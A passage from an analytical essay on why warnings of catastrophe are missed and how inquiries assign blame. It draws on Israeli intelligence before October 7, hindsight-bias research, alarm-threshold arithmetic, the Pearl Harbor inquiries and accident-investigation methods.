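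A new computer system may have made this worse. Wagner describes an internal Unit 8200 review of technology that pooled intelligence for analysts to search. Staff had previously "pushed" their assessments to senior officers, but now analysts had to "pull" the data out, which meant knowing what to search for. One junior analyst did not know Aman's term for data about who was communicating with whom, and so missed signs of unusual activity in Gaza. Hanauer and Connell recommend a database of raw reports that every analyst can access. That would have helped with the emails, but judging by the review, a database is a poor substitute for someone whose job is to alert senior officers directly.

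Rank mattered as well. Superiors told sentries that the people at the fence were farmers, and one senior commander threatened a sentry with court-martial for continuing to talk "nonsense". Some sentries believe officers ignored them because they were women. Hanauer and Connell agree that sexism played a part. Jones and Pinfold are more cautious about giving sexism much weight, since senior officers also dismissed Jericho Wall, which came from Hamas itself.

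Many of the dismissals rested on a new version of the 1973 concept. Most of Israel's leaders believed that Hamas was too weak for a large attack and that it wanted to keep the economic benefits of calm, so they assumed its drills at the fence were for show. When riots at the border grew more violent during the summer, junior officers warned that Hamas was testing Israel, and Southern Command's top intelligence officer replied that an escalation was not going to happen. On Friday, October 6, the border was unusually quiet, and commanders found that reassuring too. The assumption had survived both violence and quiet, so it no longer depended on what happened at the border.

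Aman had a "devil's advocate" department, dating from the Agranat reforms, to challenge such assumptions. Its head repeatedly warned senior officials in the last ten days of September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Hanauer and Connell treat this as an accurate forecast that leaders ignored. Wagner adds that the department was really one officer, and that he warned of shootings and kidnappings, not an invasion. A commander who believed the warning might therefore still have prepared for the wrong attack.

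Finally, leaders had moved people and attention away from Gaza. They gave higher priority to Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank. Counts differ slightly, but on October 7 the army had more than 30 battalions in the West Bank and two or three at the Gaza border. After Hamas fired thousands of rockets in 2021, intelligence staff focused on rockets, and only three people in the Gaza Division still studied Hamas's ground forces.

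Cutting intelligence collection can make later organizational filtering easier, though it is not itself filtering in the strict sense, because there is no warning yet to stop. With so few people gathering evidence on Hamas's fighters, an analyst who suspected an invasion had less to show a sceptical colonel.

### Three explanations

In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman, a former head of Southern Command, reported to the army's new chief of staff on 25 earlier military inquiries. All Israel News' *IDF's internal investigation finds major failures in military's preparedness* lists the six causes it identified:

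- a mistaken picture of Hamas and Gaza;
- the failure of intelligence to understand Hamas's intentions and give a warning;
- neglect of the Jericho Wall plan;
- a military culture in which bad habits had become normal;
- a lasting gap between the threat and the army's preparations;
- poor decisions on the final night.

Few people would dispute any of these, but they overlap. Commanders neglected Jericho Wall largely because they misjudged Hamas, and both the neglect and the misjudgment contributed to the bad decisions of the final night. The list doesn't show which correction would have been enough. However, i24NEWS's *IDF review panel* reports that the panel found the attack did not come out of an information vacuum, because the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence."

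That can be true even though the investigators of the final night said the army had been "deaf and blind", because Israel knew a lot about what Hamas was planning and very little about when it would happen. A warning without a date can still justify more troops, stronger defences and a search for signs of the date, though it is a weak reason to wake everyone on a particular night.

Hanauer and Connell go further than the panel and name two root causes, both failures of leadership. Civilian leaders moved intelligence resources away from Gaza, and military and intelligence leaders refused to question their beliefs or listen to their analysts. The strongest support for this is Jericho Wall, a plan that commanders had seen and chosen not to believe. But Hanauer and Connell also make the distinction between missing information and unheeded warnings less clear, because they write that analysts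 could point to only a handful of incidents as evidence that the plan was in motion, and that more intelligence collection might have made the case more convincing.

The study also relies mostly on press reports, including many leaks, and Wagner suspects that somebody chose the leaks to keep attention on the army's failures and away from the politicians. Civilian leaders' role is harder to trace. Jones and Pinfold largely blame the prime minister's policy of containing Hamas for the assumptions that shaped intelligence, but had seen no evidence that political leaders knew about Jericho Wall. Benjamin Netanyahu denies having had a policy of strengthening Hamas. The Turgeman panel, which worked for the army, examined only the army, and Israelis are still arguing over who should investigate the rest.

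Under Wagner's test, a catastrophe was probably an intelligence failure if different intelligence staff or methods might have changed the result, and probably wasn't if different leaders or policies could have changed it. This applies the but-for test twice, and for October 7 both answers may well be yes, since better analysts might have persuaded the generals and better generals might have listened to the analysts they had. Wagner admits that the case is hard to classify because Aman's professional standards were too vague to determine whether its staff had met them.

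The third explanation concerns technology. Roni Numa, a retired general whom the army appointed to investigate its handling of Jericho Wall, spoke about the investigation in July 2026, before it was finished. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes his shock at finding that "very serious people" in intelligence units had believed software could replace their Arabic-speaking listeners. The software converts speech to text but does not understand the culture or judge what a speaker means.

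This remark describes what people believed and is not a finding that the software missed anything. It also does not fit the best-documented warning, because the sergeant in Unit 8200 understood the drills and the warning got no further than the division's intelligence officer. If Numa is right about a wider loss of expertise, that loss would matter more for the conversations that nobody found alarming. Jones and Pinfold think that Hamas members, knowing Israel was listening, probably said what the eavesdroppers expected to hear. Software could transcribe such a conversation without error and still pass on the deception. A listener who knew the speakers might have noticed that something was wrong, though Aman's human experts were also susceptible to the concept.

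### A broken machine or misplaced trust?

The claim that technology failed on October 7 can mean either that the machines did their job badly or that people relied on them for a job they could never do. An investigator can begin with the specification. If the sensors on the wall were supposed to survive an attack and didn't, they failed. If their job was to report people crossing a fence, and planners treated them as a replacement for soldiers and early warning, the planners made the error. The investigator can look for the documents that justified reducing the garrison, which should state how much notice the planners expected.

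Even if the sensors had worked perfectly, they would have given only minutes of warning, not the hour that the battalion commander wanted. For the border as a whole, the evidence therefore points more towards misplaced trust than towards broken machines, although the machines did break. Jericho Wall strengthens this conclusion because it described how Hamas would disable cameras and communications. Hanauer and Connell could not establish whether the army had ever assessed the sensors' vulnerability or planned for losing them. If it had done neither, that would be good evidence against the planners.

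Speech-to-text software needs a different check. If Aman kept the recordings, Arabic speakers could listen to an undated sample that mixes recordings from before the attack with others from quieter periods, and compare what they heard with the transcripts. Wrong or missing words would show that the software had failed. If the words were right but the listeners noticed threats, codes or play-acting that readers of the transcripts had missed, the mistake was relying on transcription software to convey what the speakers meant. If the important conversations were never recorded, the software is irrelevant and the investigator should look at who turned off the collection.

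Israeli intelligence also placed too much trust in collection as a whole. According to Wagner, Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, received a warning from a source in Gaza about two months before the attack. Hanauer and Connell describe it as a report that Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September in 2023. Managers did not pass the warning to their superiors, reasoning that if an attack were really close, "we'll receive additional intelligence". But by then Unit 8200 was no longer collecting in Gaza at night or at weekends.

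## Was the miss an error, or visible only afterwards?

Anyone who knows that Hamas attacked on October 7 reads the earlier warnings differently than the officers who dismissed them did. Investigators of a missed flood or a burst pipeline have the same problem, because they start out knowing which alert mattered. Psychologists have measured how much that knowledge distorts judgement.

### What knowing the outcome does

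Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with a sentence added about how the event had ended. Each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false.

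Students who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, the reported ending seemed more likely to students who had read it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the ending also changed which facts looked important. In one version, students rated how relevant it was that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. The average was 5.8 out of 7 among those who read that the British had won and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had.

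Fischhoff then told new students to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still overrated its likelihood by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and overrated its likelihood by 8.7 points. An inquiry has a similar task when it judges what a reasonable analyst would have thought.

Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the participants remembered their estimates for events they believed had happened as higher than they were. An investigator should therefore trust what a witness wrote before a disaster more than the witness's memory of having been worried.

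Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a clear effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one further attempt, which also failed. The size of the effect in short written stories is therefore uncertain. The bias is still worth taking seriously, because researchers have found it in many experimental and real-world settings, according to Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). The same review reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct what they could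 see at the time might help.

Some of the shift can be legitimate learning. In Fischhoff's example, a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four nearly identical wars should think such victories more likely after learning of another. A catastrophe can also show that a hazard is more common than anyone believed, which is a good reason to change the threshold for the next case. The analyst on duty before the catastrophe did not have that evidence.

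### Judging a decision by its result

A related problem is outcome bias, where people rate a decision as worse when it turns out badly, even if they know what the odds were. In the first experiment of Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if the patient died.

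Their second experiment, with 41 students, included a case that is closer to a missed warning. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but wrongly flag 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, the chance of cancer would be

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

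No test result could have changed the treatment, so the physician was right to skip the test. Students rated the decision to skip it −1.0 if the woman was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer, on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated the decision to order the useless test 11.2, even though the test missed the cancer. An inquiry can make the same mistake by criticizing someone for not running a check without asking whether any result would have changed what happened next.

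In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Most participants thought the outcome should count. The 44 who thought it shouldn't still rated the decision higher after a success, but by a smaller margin.

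Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome, such as a space-shuttle accident, can be evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. But once investigators have the logs and messages, they know most of what that person knew, so the outcome should add little evidence about the decision.

### Signals, noise and inevitable failures

In a 1962 book, Roberta Wohlstetter made a similar argument about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She argued that the true signals were there but were buried in noise, the other information that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. In a passage Fischhoff quotes, she wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear", while beforehand it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff's introduction to his hindsight research, credits the book as a strong influence and describes how it traced the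 blame placed on the Navy commander, Kimmel, to this hindsight effect.

The economist Thomas Schelling added in the book's foreword that people often cannot rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts went further, arguing that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and most cures create new problems. In 1973, for example, Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May than in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff lost credibility. According to a footnote in the article, this left him unable to sway his colleagues in October, when he was right. Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who boasted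 of having been wrong only twice while denying every prediction of war during his service from 1903 to 1950.

Erik Dahl, another political scientist, replies that warnings can succeed if they are specific enough to act on and leaders are receptive. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* similarly argues that institutions often fail to act on correct warnings, but that this is not inevitable. Its author led a corporate intelligence team that forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Hanauer and Connell think Israel would probably have prevented or contained the October 7 attack if it had properly analyzed, shared and acted on the intelligence it already had.

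These replies contradict Betts less than they seem to. Kitchens notes in *Crisis and Intelligence* that Betts also blames leaders more than analysts, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can make leaders receptive often enough. Successful warnings are also hard to count, because a warning that leads the attacker to call off the attack looks like a false alarm, as Betts's article acknowledges. Lists of famous failures therefore probably make warning look more hopeless than it is.

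Neither side's general claim settles a particular case. Even if some misses are inevitable, the one under investigation may have been a blunder. But finding a true signal in the files is weak evidence of a blunder. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts the proposition that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. Investigators therefore also need to know how many similar signals came to nothing.

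### One real flag in 112

Suppose a detector screens a million cases, and one in 10,000 is a real threat. The detector catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All cases | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are real, or about one in 112. The detector is useful, since a flag makes a threat about 89 times as likely as it was before. But an analyst who dismisses a flag will still be right 99.1% of the time.

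Dismissing a flag may have followed a sound policy even if it looks terrible to an inquiry that sees only that flag and the catastrophe that followed. Whether it did depends on the consequences of a false alarm and how much harm a response could have prevented.

### When is it worth acting?

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, given everything the analyst knows. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no hazard, and let L be the loss that acting would avert when the hazard is real, minus the cost of acting.

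Acting brings an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

With p at one in 112, acting is worthwhile if L is more than about 111 times C. The loss averted has to exceed about $22,000 to justify a phone call costing $200 in staff time, and about $111 million to justify an evacuation costing $1 million. The same flag can therefore justify a phone call but not an evacuation. An investigator who asks only whether the analyst should have ordered the evacuation may excuse someone who should at least have made the call.

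The rule can also be used to judge a threshold. In the invented flood service, lowering the software's setting from 3.5 metres to 3 catches four more floods and adds 39 false alarms, which is worthwhile if L is more than about 10 times C. Lowering it again to 2.5 metres catches one more flood and adds 98 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if L is more than 98 times C. A manager who chose 3 metres from these three settings was acting as if a missed flood were between 10 and 98 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be fine for an empty field, but at a campsite full of sleeping people, a missed flood could be thousands of times worse than waking everyone for nothing, and 2.5 metres would be the better choice.

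The larger L is, the lower the threshold. This is one reason to tolerate false alarms about earthquakes, where people may only have to take cover for a moment. *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it* (Lin, 2019) describes a simulation by US scientists that favoured more alerts, with more false alarms, over waiting for certainty. Waiting also leaves people less time to act. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* explains that an alert may have to go out before anyone knows how strong the earthquake will be.

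### Why the threshold can't keep falling

If L is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million. But in the detector example, one case in 10,000 is a threat. Following the rule would therefore mean acting on all million cases, whether or not the detector flagged them, which would make the detector pointless.

In practice, C rises as false alarms increase. A team that can investigate 1,000 flags a year can't investigate 10,089, and every harmless flag it investigates may displace a real one. Wrongly accusing someone also does much more harm than needlessly waking a camper, which matters for OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police.

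Too many false alarms can also reduce L, because a warning averts less harm if people stop listening. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false in 2011. The National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents of Joplin, Missouri, complacent before that year's deadly tornado. If false alarms halve the share of people who respond, they roughly halve the value of every later warning. Explaining each false alarm, as the Global Disaster Preparedness Center recommends in *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), may limit this effect.

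L is also easy to overestimate, because it includes only the loss that acting would prevent. If an evacuation succeeds one time in ten, L is about a tenth of what the hazard would destroy. For rare catastrophes, both figures may be uncertain by more than a factor of 100, and the threshold would then be just as uncertain.

Finally, the rule ignores the option of waiting for more information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis applied to Pearl Harbor, considers an analyst who can raise the alarm now or wait to learn more. Waiting an hour for another gauge reading can be sensible when a river is rising slowly but can be fatal when it is rising fast. An investigator should distinguish an analyst who closed a flag for good from one who planned to look again.

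### A fair test of the dismissal

Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't work well, so it is better not to tell them what it was. Investigators can mix the alert that preceded the catastrophe with similar alerts that didn't precede one, and ask trained reviewers what they would have done with each. The reviewers get only the information and time that the original analyst had. Fischhoff's students who read the passage without an ending also made their judgments without knowing the outcome.

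With ten reviewers, the results might look like this:

| Would pass on the fatal alert | Would pass on a typical harmless alert | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The analyst missed something that most colleagues would have noticed |
| 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The fatal alert looked like all the others |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | The reviewers have a lower threshold than the analyst had |

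In the last case, an inquiry that showed reviewers only the fatal alert would report that eight out of ten experts would have acted on it. The same experts would have acted on nearly every alert, so this figure alone would not show that the miss was an error. The inquiry would also have to ask whether the service could have acted on that many alerts.

The middle result doesn't rule out that the organization was at fault. Reviewers with Enbridge's training, for example, might have misread the Marshall alarms just as the first two shifts did. Including some outside reviewers would help show whether the training was at fault.

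It is safer to draw the harmless alerts at random from the same period and the same kind of alert, because an investigator who picks them by hand may choose ones that look obviously harmless. Reviewers should see the original records rather than the inquiry's summary, because a summary written afterwards can pass on its writer's bias. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias, found that reading a distorted article can increase the reader's own bias. Reviewers will also probably guess that one of the alerts ended badly and be more careful than they would be on an ordinary shift. That should affect all the alerts, so the difference between the results for the fatal alert and the rest is more informative than either result alone. Reviewers may recognize a famous case, and then the test won't work.

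### A fair test of the threshold

If the analyst applied the threshold correctly, investigators next judge the threshold by what people knew when they set it. They need the base-rate estimates, false-alarm counts and any earlier near misses from that time. They can then work out what ratio of L to C would have justified the threshold, and ask whether anyone could have defended that ratio before the disaster.

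The suppressed altitude alarm at Guam fails this test by a wide margin. After the FAA restored the alarm, controllers got about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or roughly 66,000 in ten years. Suppose the alarm would prevent only one crash per decade like that of flight 801, which killed 228 people. Suppressing it would make sense only if nuisance alarms caused about one death for every 290 alarms. If controllers had grown so used to the alarm that it worked one time in ten, the figure would be one death for every 2,900. These crash rates are guesses, but even one crash a century with a fully effective alarm would give about the same figure of one in 2,900. The FAA could have done this calculation without knowing about flight 801, because it already knew about the Kansas City accident.

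## Does the kind of inquiry decide who is blamed?

To judge a dismissed alert fairly, investigators need access to the records and the authority to ask about the people who set the threshold. Inquiries differ a lot in both, but most disasters get only one main inquiry, so nobody can tell how another would have judged them. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, is an exception. Nine official inquiries examined it between 1941 and 1946, and the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995) later reviewed their findings.

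### The radar at Opana

The attack on Pearl Harbor began at 7:55 a.m. and killed 2,403 Americans. Almost an hour earlier, at 7:02, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott had picked up the approaching aircraft while practising with the equipment at a radar station, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*. They reported this to the Army's information center at Fort Shafter, where most of the staff had just gone to breakfast. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, on his second day of training there, took the report. He knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due that morning, assumed the radar was showing those, and told the operators not to worry. They kept tracking the aircraft until about 7:40, when background interference hid the signal, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*.

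Blaming Tyler for dismissing a working sensor's warning leaves out the Army's radar schedule. The Army was running its radars only for training, and on Sundays only from 4 to 7 a.m., according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The Opana crew detected the Japanese planes two minutes after the scheduled shutdown. If the crew had switched off on time, there would have been no report to dismiss, and the fleet would have been just as surprised.

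It is also unclear how much a better answer from Tyler would have changed. The Army's fighters were on four-hour alert, and most of its anti-aircraft batteries came into action only two and a half to three hours after the attack. A 53-minute warning would have been too short for either. The ships could have used it, since their guns were firing within five minutes of the attack even without warning. So Tyler's dismissal probably led to deaths in the harbour, but most of the Army's defences would have been too late whatever he had said.

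### Who blamed whom

The inquiries concentrated on people far senior to Tyler. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short commanded the Army in Hawaii and was responsible for protecting the fleet. Their superiors in Washington had secret intelligence from decoded Japanese diplomatic messages, code-named MAGIC. *The Investigations* (2021), a short history by the US National Security Agency, explains that MAGIC did not reveal Japan's military plans. But some of the messages pointed towards Hawaii. In one, Tokyo told its agents there to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. Washington never told Kimmel or Short about that message.

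| Inquiry | Members | Question | Use of MAGIC | Whom it held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox, December 1941 | The Navy Secretary | What happened, and why? | Brief mention | Both services in Hawaii, for being unready |
| Roberts Commission, 1941–42 | A Supreme Court justice and four senior officers | Did errors or derelictions by Army or Navy personnel help the enemy? | Discussion without the details | Kimmel and Short, for "dereliction of duty" |
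| Army Pearl Harbor Board, 1944 | Three Army generals | What are the facts? | Last week of hearings only | Short, the Secretary of State, and Generals Marshall and Gerow in Washington |
| Navy Court of Inquiry, 1944 | Three admirals | Did anyone in the Navy commit an offence or deserve serious blame? | Full | Nobody in the Navy seriously, though it faulted Admiral Stark in Washington |
| Joint Congressional Committee, 1945–46 | Ten members of Congress | What were the facts and circumstances? | Full | Kimmel and Short, for "errors of judgment", and the War and Navy Departments |
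| Department of Defense, 1995 | An under secretary | Was the treatment of Kimmel and Short too harsh? | Full | Many people, with Kimmel and Short still accountable |

The other four inquiries mostly gathered more evidence. *Prior Investigations Concerning the Pearl Harbor Attack*, an appendix to the congressional report, sets out their instructions.

The mandates explain some of the differences. President Roosevelt's order confined the Roberts Commission to the conduct of Army and Navy personnel, so faulting the State Department or the president was outside its task. The Navy Court could judge only people in the Navy. The Army Board had the widest instructions of the wartime panels. It was told to find the facts and recommend whatever it thought proper, and it was the one that criticized a member of the cabinet.

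Secrecy could distort the result only in Washington's favor. MAGIC was the main evidence of what Washington had known and failed to pass on. An inquiry that left out its contents lost much of the case against Washington but kept the case against the commanders in Hawaii, which rested on the "war warning" messages of November 27. A week after the attack, Knox had already told the president that neither commander knew about the intercepted messages. The Roberts Commission discussed MAGIC but did not cover who had received it, and its report acknowledged that the evidence touched on subjects that should stay secret.

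It is less clear how a panel's membership affects whom it blames. The Navy Court's conclusion is consistent with a service protecting its own people, but the Army Board criticized the Army's own chief of staff, George Marshall, in the middle of a war. Neither service treated its panel's findings as final. Admiral Ernest King, by then chief of naval operations, rejected the Navy Court's conclusion and found that Stark and Kimmel had lacked the "superior judgment" their rank required, and the new Navy Secretary agreed. The Secretary of War sent a major, Henry Clausen, to take more testimony. The Army's chief lawyer then re-examined the Top Secret report containing the Army Board's most sensitive evidence, in light of new evidence and "modifications of previous testimony". The power to reopen a finding may therefore matter as much as the choice of who writes it.

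The inquiries differed in mandate, members, evidence and date all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the kind of inquiry. The Roberts Commission reported less than seven weeks into the war, when Kimmel was getting death threats, and Congress reported after victory. The Army Board and the Navy Court are the closest match, because one act of Congress created both and they sat during the same months, but even they differed in mandate and in their use of MAGIC.

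The inquiries also disagreed about whether Kimmel and Short had conferred, and each described the half of what happened that suited its verdict. The Roberts Commission charged the two men with dereliction for failing to confer about what the warnings meant. The Navy Court, whose report the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) printed in its record, found that they "invariably did so" when messages about Japan arrived. The 1995 review resolves most of this disagreement. The two men did discuss the warning of November 27, and agreed that an attack would come in the western Pacific, but they did not confer about the things that mattered. Each thought it improper to inquire into the other's work. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols and apparently never asked, and Kimmel did not tell Short that intelligence had lost track of several Japanese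 aircraft carriers.

### What a method makes investigators look for

The investigators' method influences an inquiry's result, as do its mandate and members, but the method is less visible. Three methods dominate the research on accidents, and Pearl Harbor shows how they differ.

James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are either active failures, meaning mistakes by people in direct contact with the hazard, or latent conditions, such as poor training, that can go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up. At Pearl Harbor the slices would include the decrypts, the air patrols and the radar. An investigator using this model would look for the hole in each slice and trace it back to managers' decisions, usually stopping there.

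The picture fits a warning chain less well, because one break can stop a warning. Patrols and radar were alternatives, like slices. But the radar operators and Tyler were links in one chain, so the operators' good work could not make up for Tyler's mistake.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed the AcciMap, a diagram with government at the top, then regulators, company management, technical managers and staff, and finally the equipment. Arrows show how decisions on one level shaped conditions on another. An AcciMap of Pearl Harbor would start with the national strategy that gave the Atlantic priority for scarce aircraft, and with the separate Army and Navy departments, which only the president could make work together. Tyler would be near the bottom. The method leads investigators to look for ordinary decisions that did harm in combination, and it goes no higher than government. However,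 an arrow shows only that one thing influenced another. Investigators need a but-for test to judge whether the warning would have got through without that influence.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, attributes accidents to inadequate control rather than a chain of failures. In her model, STAMP, a controller can be a person, an organization or a program. It gives instructions, gets feedback, and acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. To apply STAMP to an accident, investigators follow a procedure called CAST. They draw the control structure, then work out what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.

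An analyst using CAST would pick out an exchange that a search for broken parts could easily miss, because both messages arrived. On November 27, Marshall ordered Short to carry out reconnaissance and report what measures he had taken. Short assumed the order was badly worded, since the Navy had taken over long-range reconnaissance, and replied with a plan against sabotage. Apparently nobody in the War Department noticed that the reply left reconnaissance out. Officials in Washington thought Hawaii was on guard, while the commanders there were relying on Washington to notify them of an attack.

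A CAST analysis covers only the control structure, and the investigator chooses its boundary. It also doesn't rank causes or identify a main one. That suits engineers who want a list of repairs, but it gives a court or a bereaved family little help in deciding who is to blame.

### Finding what you look for

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight treated accidents as sequences in which hidden weaknesses combine with triggering events, much as in the Swiss cheese model. They argue that every manual contains a theory of how accidents happen, that investigators find the kinds of cause the theory describes, and that organizations then fix what the investigators found. In a follow-up study, they interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that many investigations stopped at causes for which a practical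 remedy already existed. This produces recommendations efficiently but leaves out causes that nobody yet knows how to fix.

A manual's theory limits what investigators look for, but this doesn't show that their findings are wrong. A better check is to apply several methods to the same accident. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) does this for a 2008 flash flood in a New Zealand gorge that killed six students and their teacher. It compares AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS (a checklist based on Reason's model), which led to significantly different conclusions. Some of the differences come from how the methods are designed. The standard HFACS checklist ends at the organization's own management, so an investigator who follows it has no category for a regulator's failure.

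Underwood and Waterson (2014) found less disagreement in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*. They analyzed a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg in northern England with AcciMap, STAMP and an Australian method based on the Swiss cheese model. All three methods could take in the wider system, and Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still usable. The analyst's skill may therefore matter more than the choice of method. Both studies relied on other people's completed investigations, though, so every method started from the same facts. In a real inquiry, the method also influences which documents investigators request and whom they interview, so the differences could be larger.

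### Keeping investigators out of court

Some countries try to protect safety investigations by separating them from lawsuits. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 1974 that took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so that the board could criticize the department freely. The president appoints the board's five members, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

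The same independence would be hard to maintain if every finding decided a lawsuit, so federal law bars the use of any part of a board report, including its probable cause, as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. But lawyers can still use the factual reports that the NTSB's investigators write, and they can hire experts to draw conclusions from them. Criminal cases can also go ahead, as the Tempe operator's did.

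The NTSB invites the organizations involved in an accident, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to supply technical experts who work under its own investigators. It calls this the party system. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties help establish the facts and can propose findings, but the board writes the analysis itself.

Letting companies take part in an investigation gives the NTSB access to engineers who know the equipment, but it also gives the companies an early view of evidence that may later be used against them. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND Corporation review that the NTSB requested, warned that parties who expect to be sued have a conflict of interest. The board can remove a party, as it did in 2018 when Tesla released information early during a fatal crash investigation. Parties can also still be blamed. The FAA is a party to every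 aviation investigation, yet the NTSB listed it first in the probable cause of the Potomac collision. RAND's concern remains, however, because a party is more likely to influence an investigation by leaving things out, and omissions are hard to see in a finished report.

### Inquiries that name no culprit

The main argument for no-fault inquiries is that they produce better evidence. A forecaster who expects to be dismissed for closing a flag has a strong incentive to hide why they closed it, which is what the next forecaster needs to know.

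Pearl Harbor also suggests that liability can distort an inquiry's findings. "Dereliction of duty" sounded harsh but was not then an offence under military law, unlike "culpable inefficiency". The Department of Defense thinks that officials seemed to avoid words that would lead to a court-martial, which would almost certainly have exposed MAGIC during the war. Kimmel asked for a court-martial anyway, to clear his name, but never got one, so no court ever tested the public accusation against him. His family later complained that he could not call or cross-examine witnesses, and the Department of Defense replied that those rights belong to trials, not investigations. That would be a good answer for an inquiry that only explained what happened, but the Roberts Commission accused Kimmel by name, and anyone accused that way should have some of the protections of a trial.

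The opposing argument is that an inquiry into causes spreads responsibility so widely that nobody in charge is held accountable. Military tradition avoids this by ignoring causation. The 1995 review applied the rule that a commander is accountable for everything a unit does or fails to do, so the commander answers for a surprise attack, not the sentry or the intelligence officer. The review could therefore find that responsibility was "broadly shared" and still refuse to recommend promoting Kimmel and Short posthumously. The rule keeps blame off subordinates such as Lieutenant Tyler, but it can also put blame on a commander who did nothing wrong.

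Some of the disagreement disappears if we separate naming a decision from punishing the person who made it. The NTSB's report on Guam named no culprit but still described the suppression of the alarm in detail. A no-fault report cannot settle whether an official should keep the job. A second body can, using the same logs and equipment but taking its own testimony, so that witnesses can speak to the safety investigators without giving evidence against themselves. Adding a second inquiry costs more and takes longer, and the critics of no-fault inquiries are right if it never takes place.

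### Who investigates October 7?

Israel is having this argument now. State Comptroller Matanyahu Engelman heads the national audit office, which had published nearly 50 reports on the war and the failures before it by June 2026. A High Court decision had frozen eight more, four of them on what Engelman called the core of the failure. On June 24, according to Arutz Sheva's *מבקר המדינה* (2026), Engelman told a conference that some of the petitioners had urged him to drop the chapter on responsibility and publish the rest. He refused, and said that the word "responsibility" must not disappear from public debate. The article's headline attributes the request to senior officials, but in the remarks it quotes, he mentions only petitioners. Engelman listed the parties as the army's public defenders, a campaign group for clean government, and former chiefs of staff. They had different interests,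 so the request is not clear evidence of leaders trying to escape blame.

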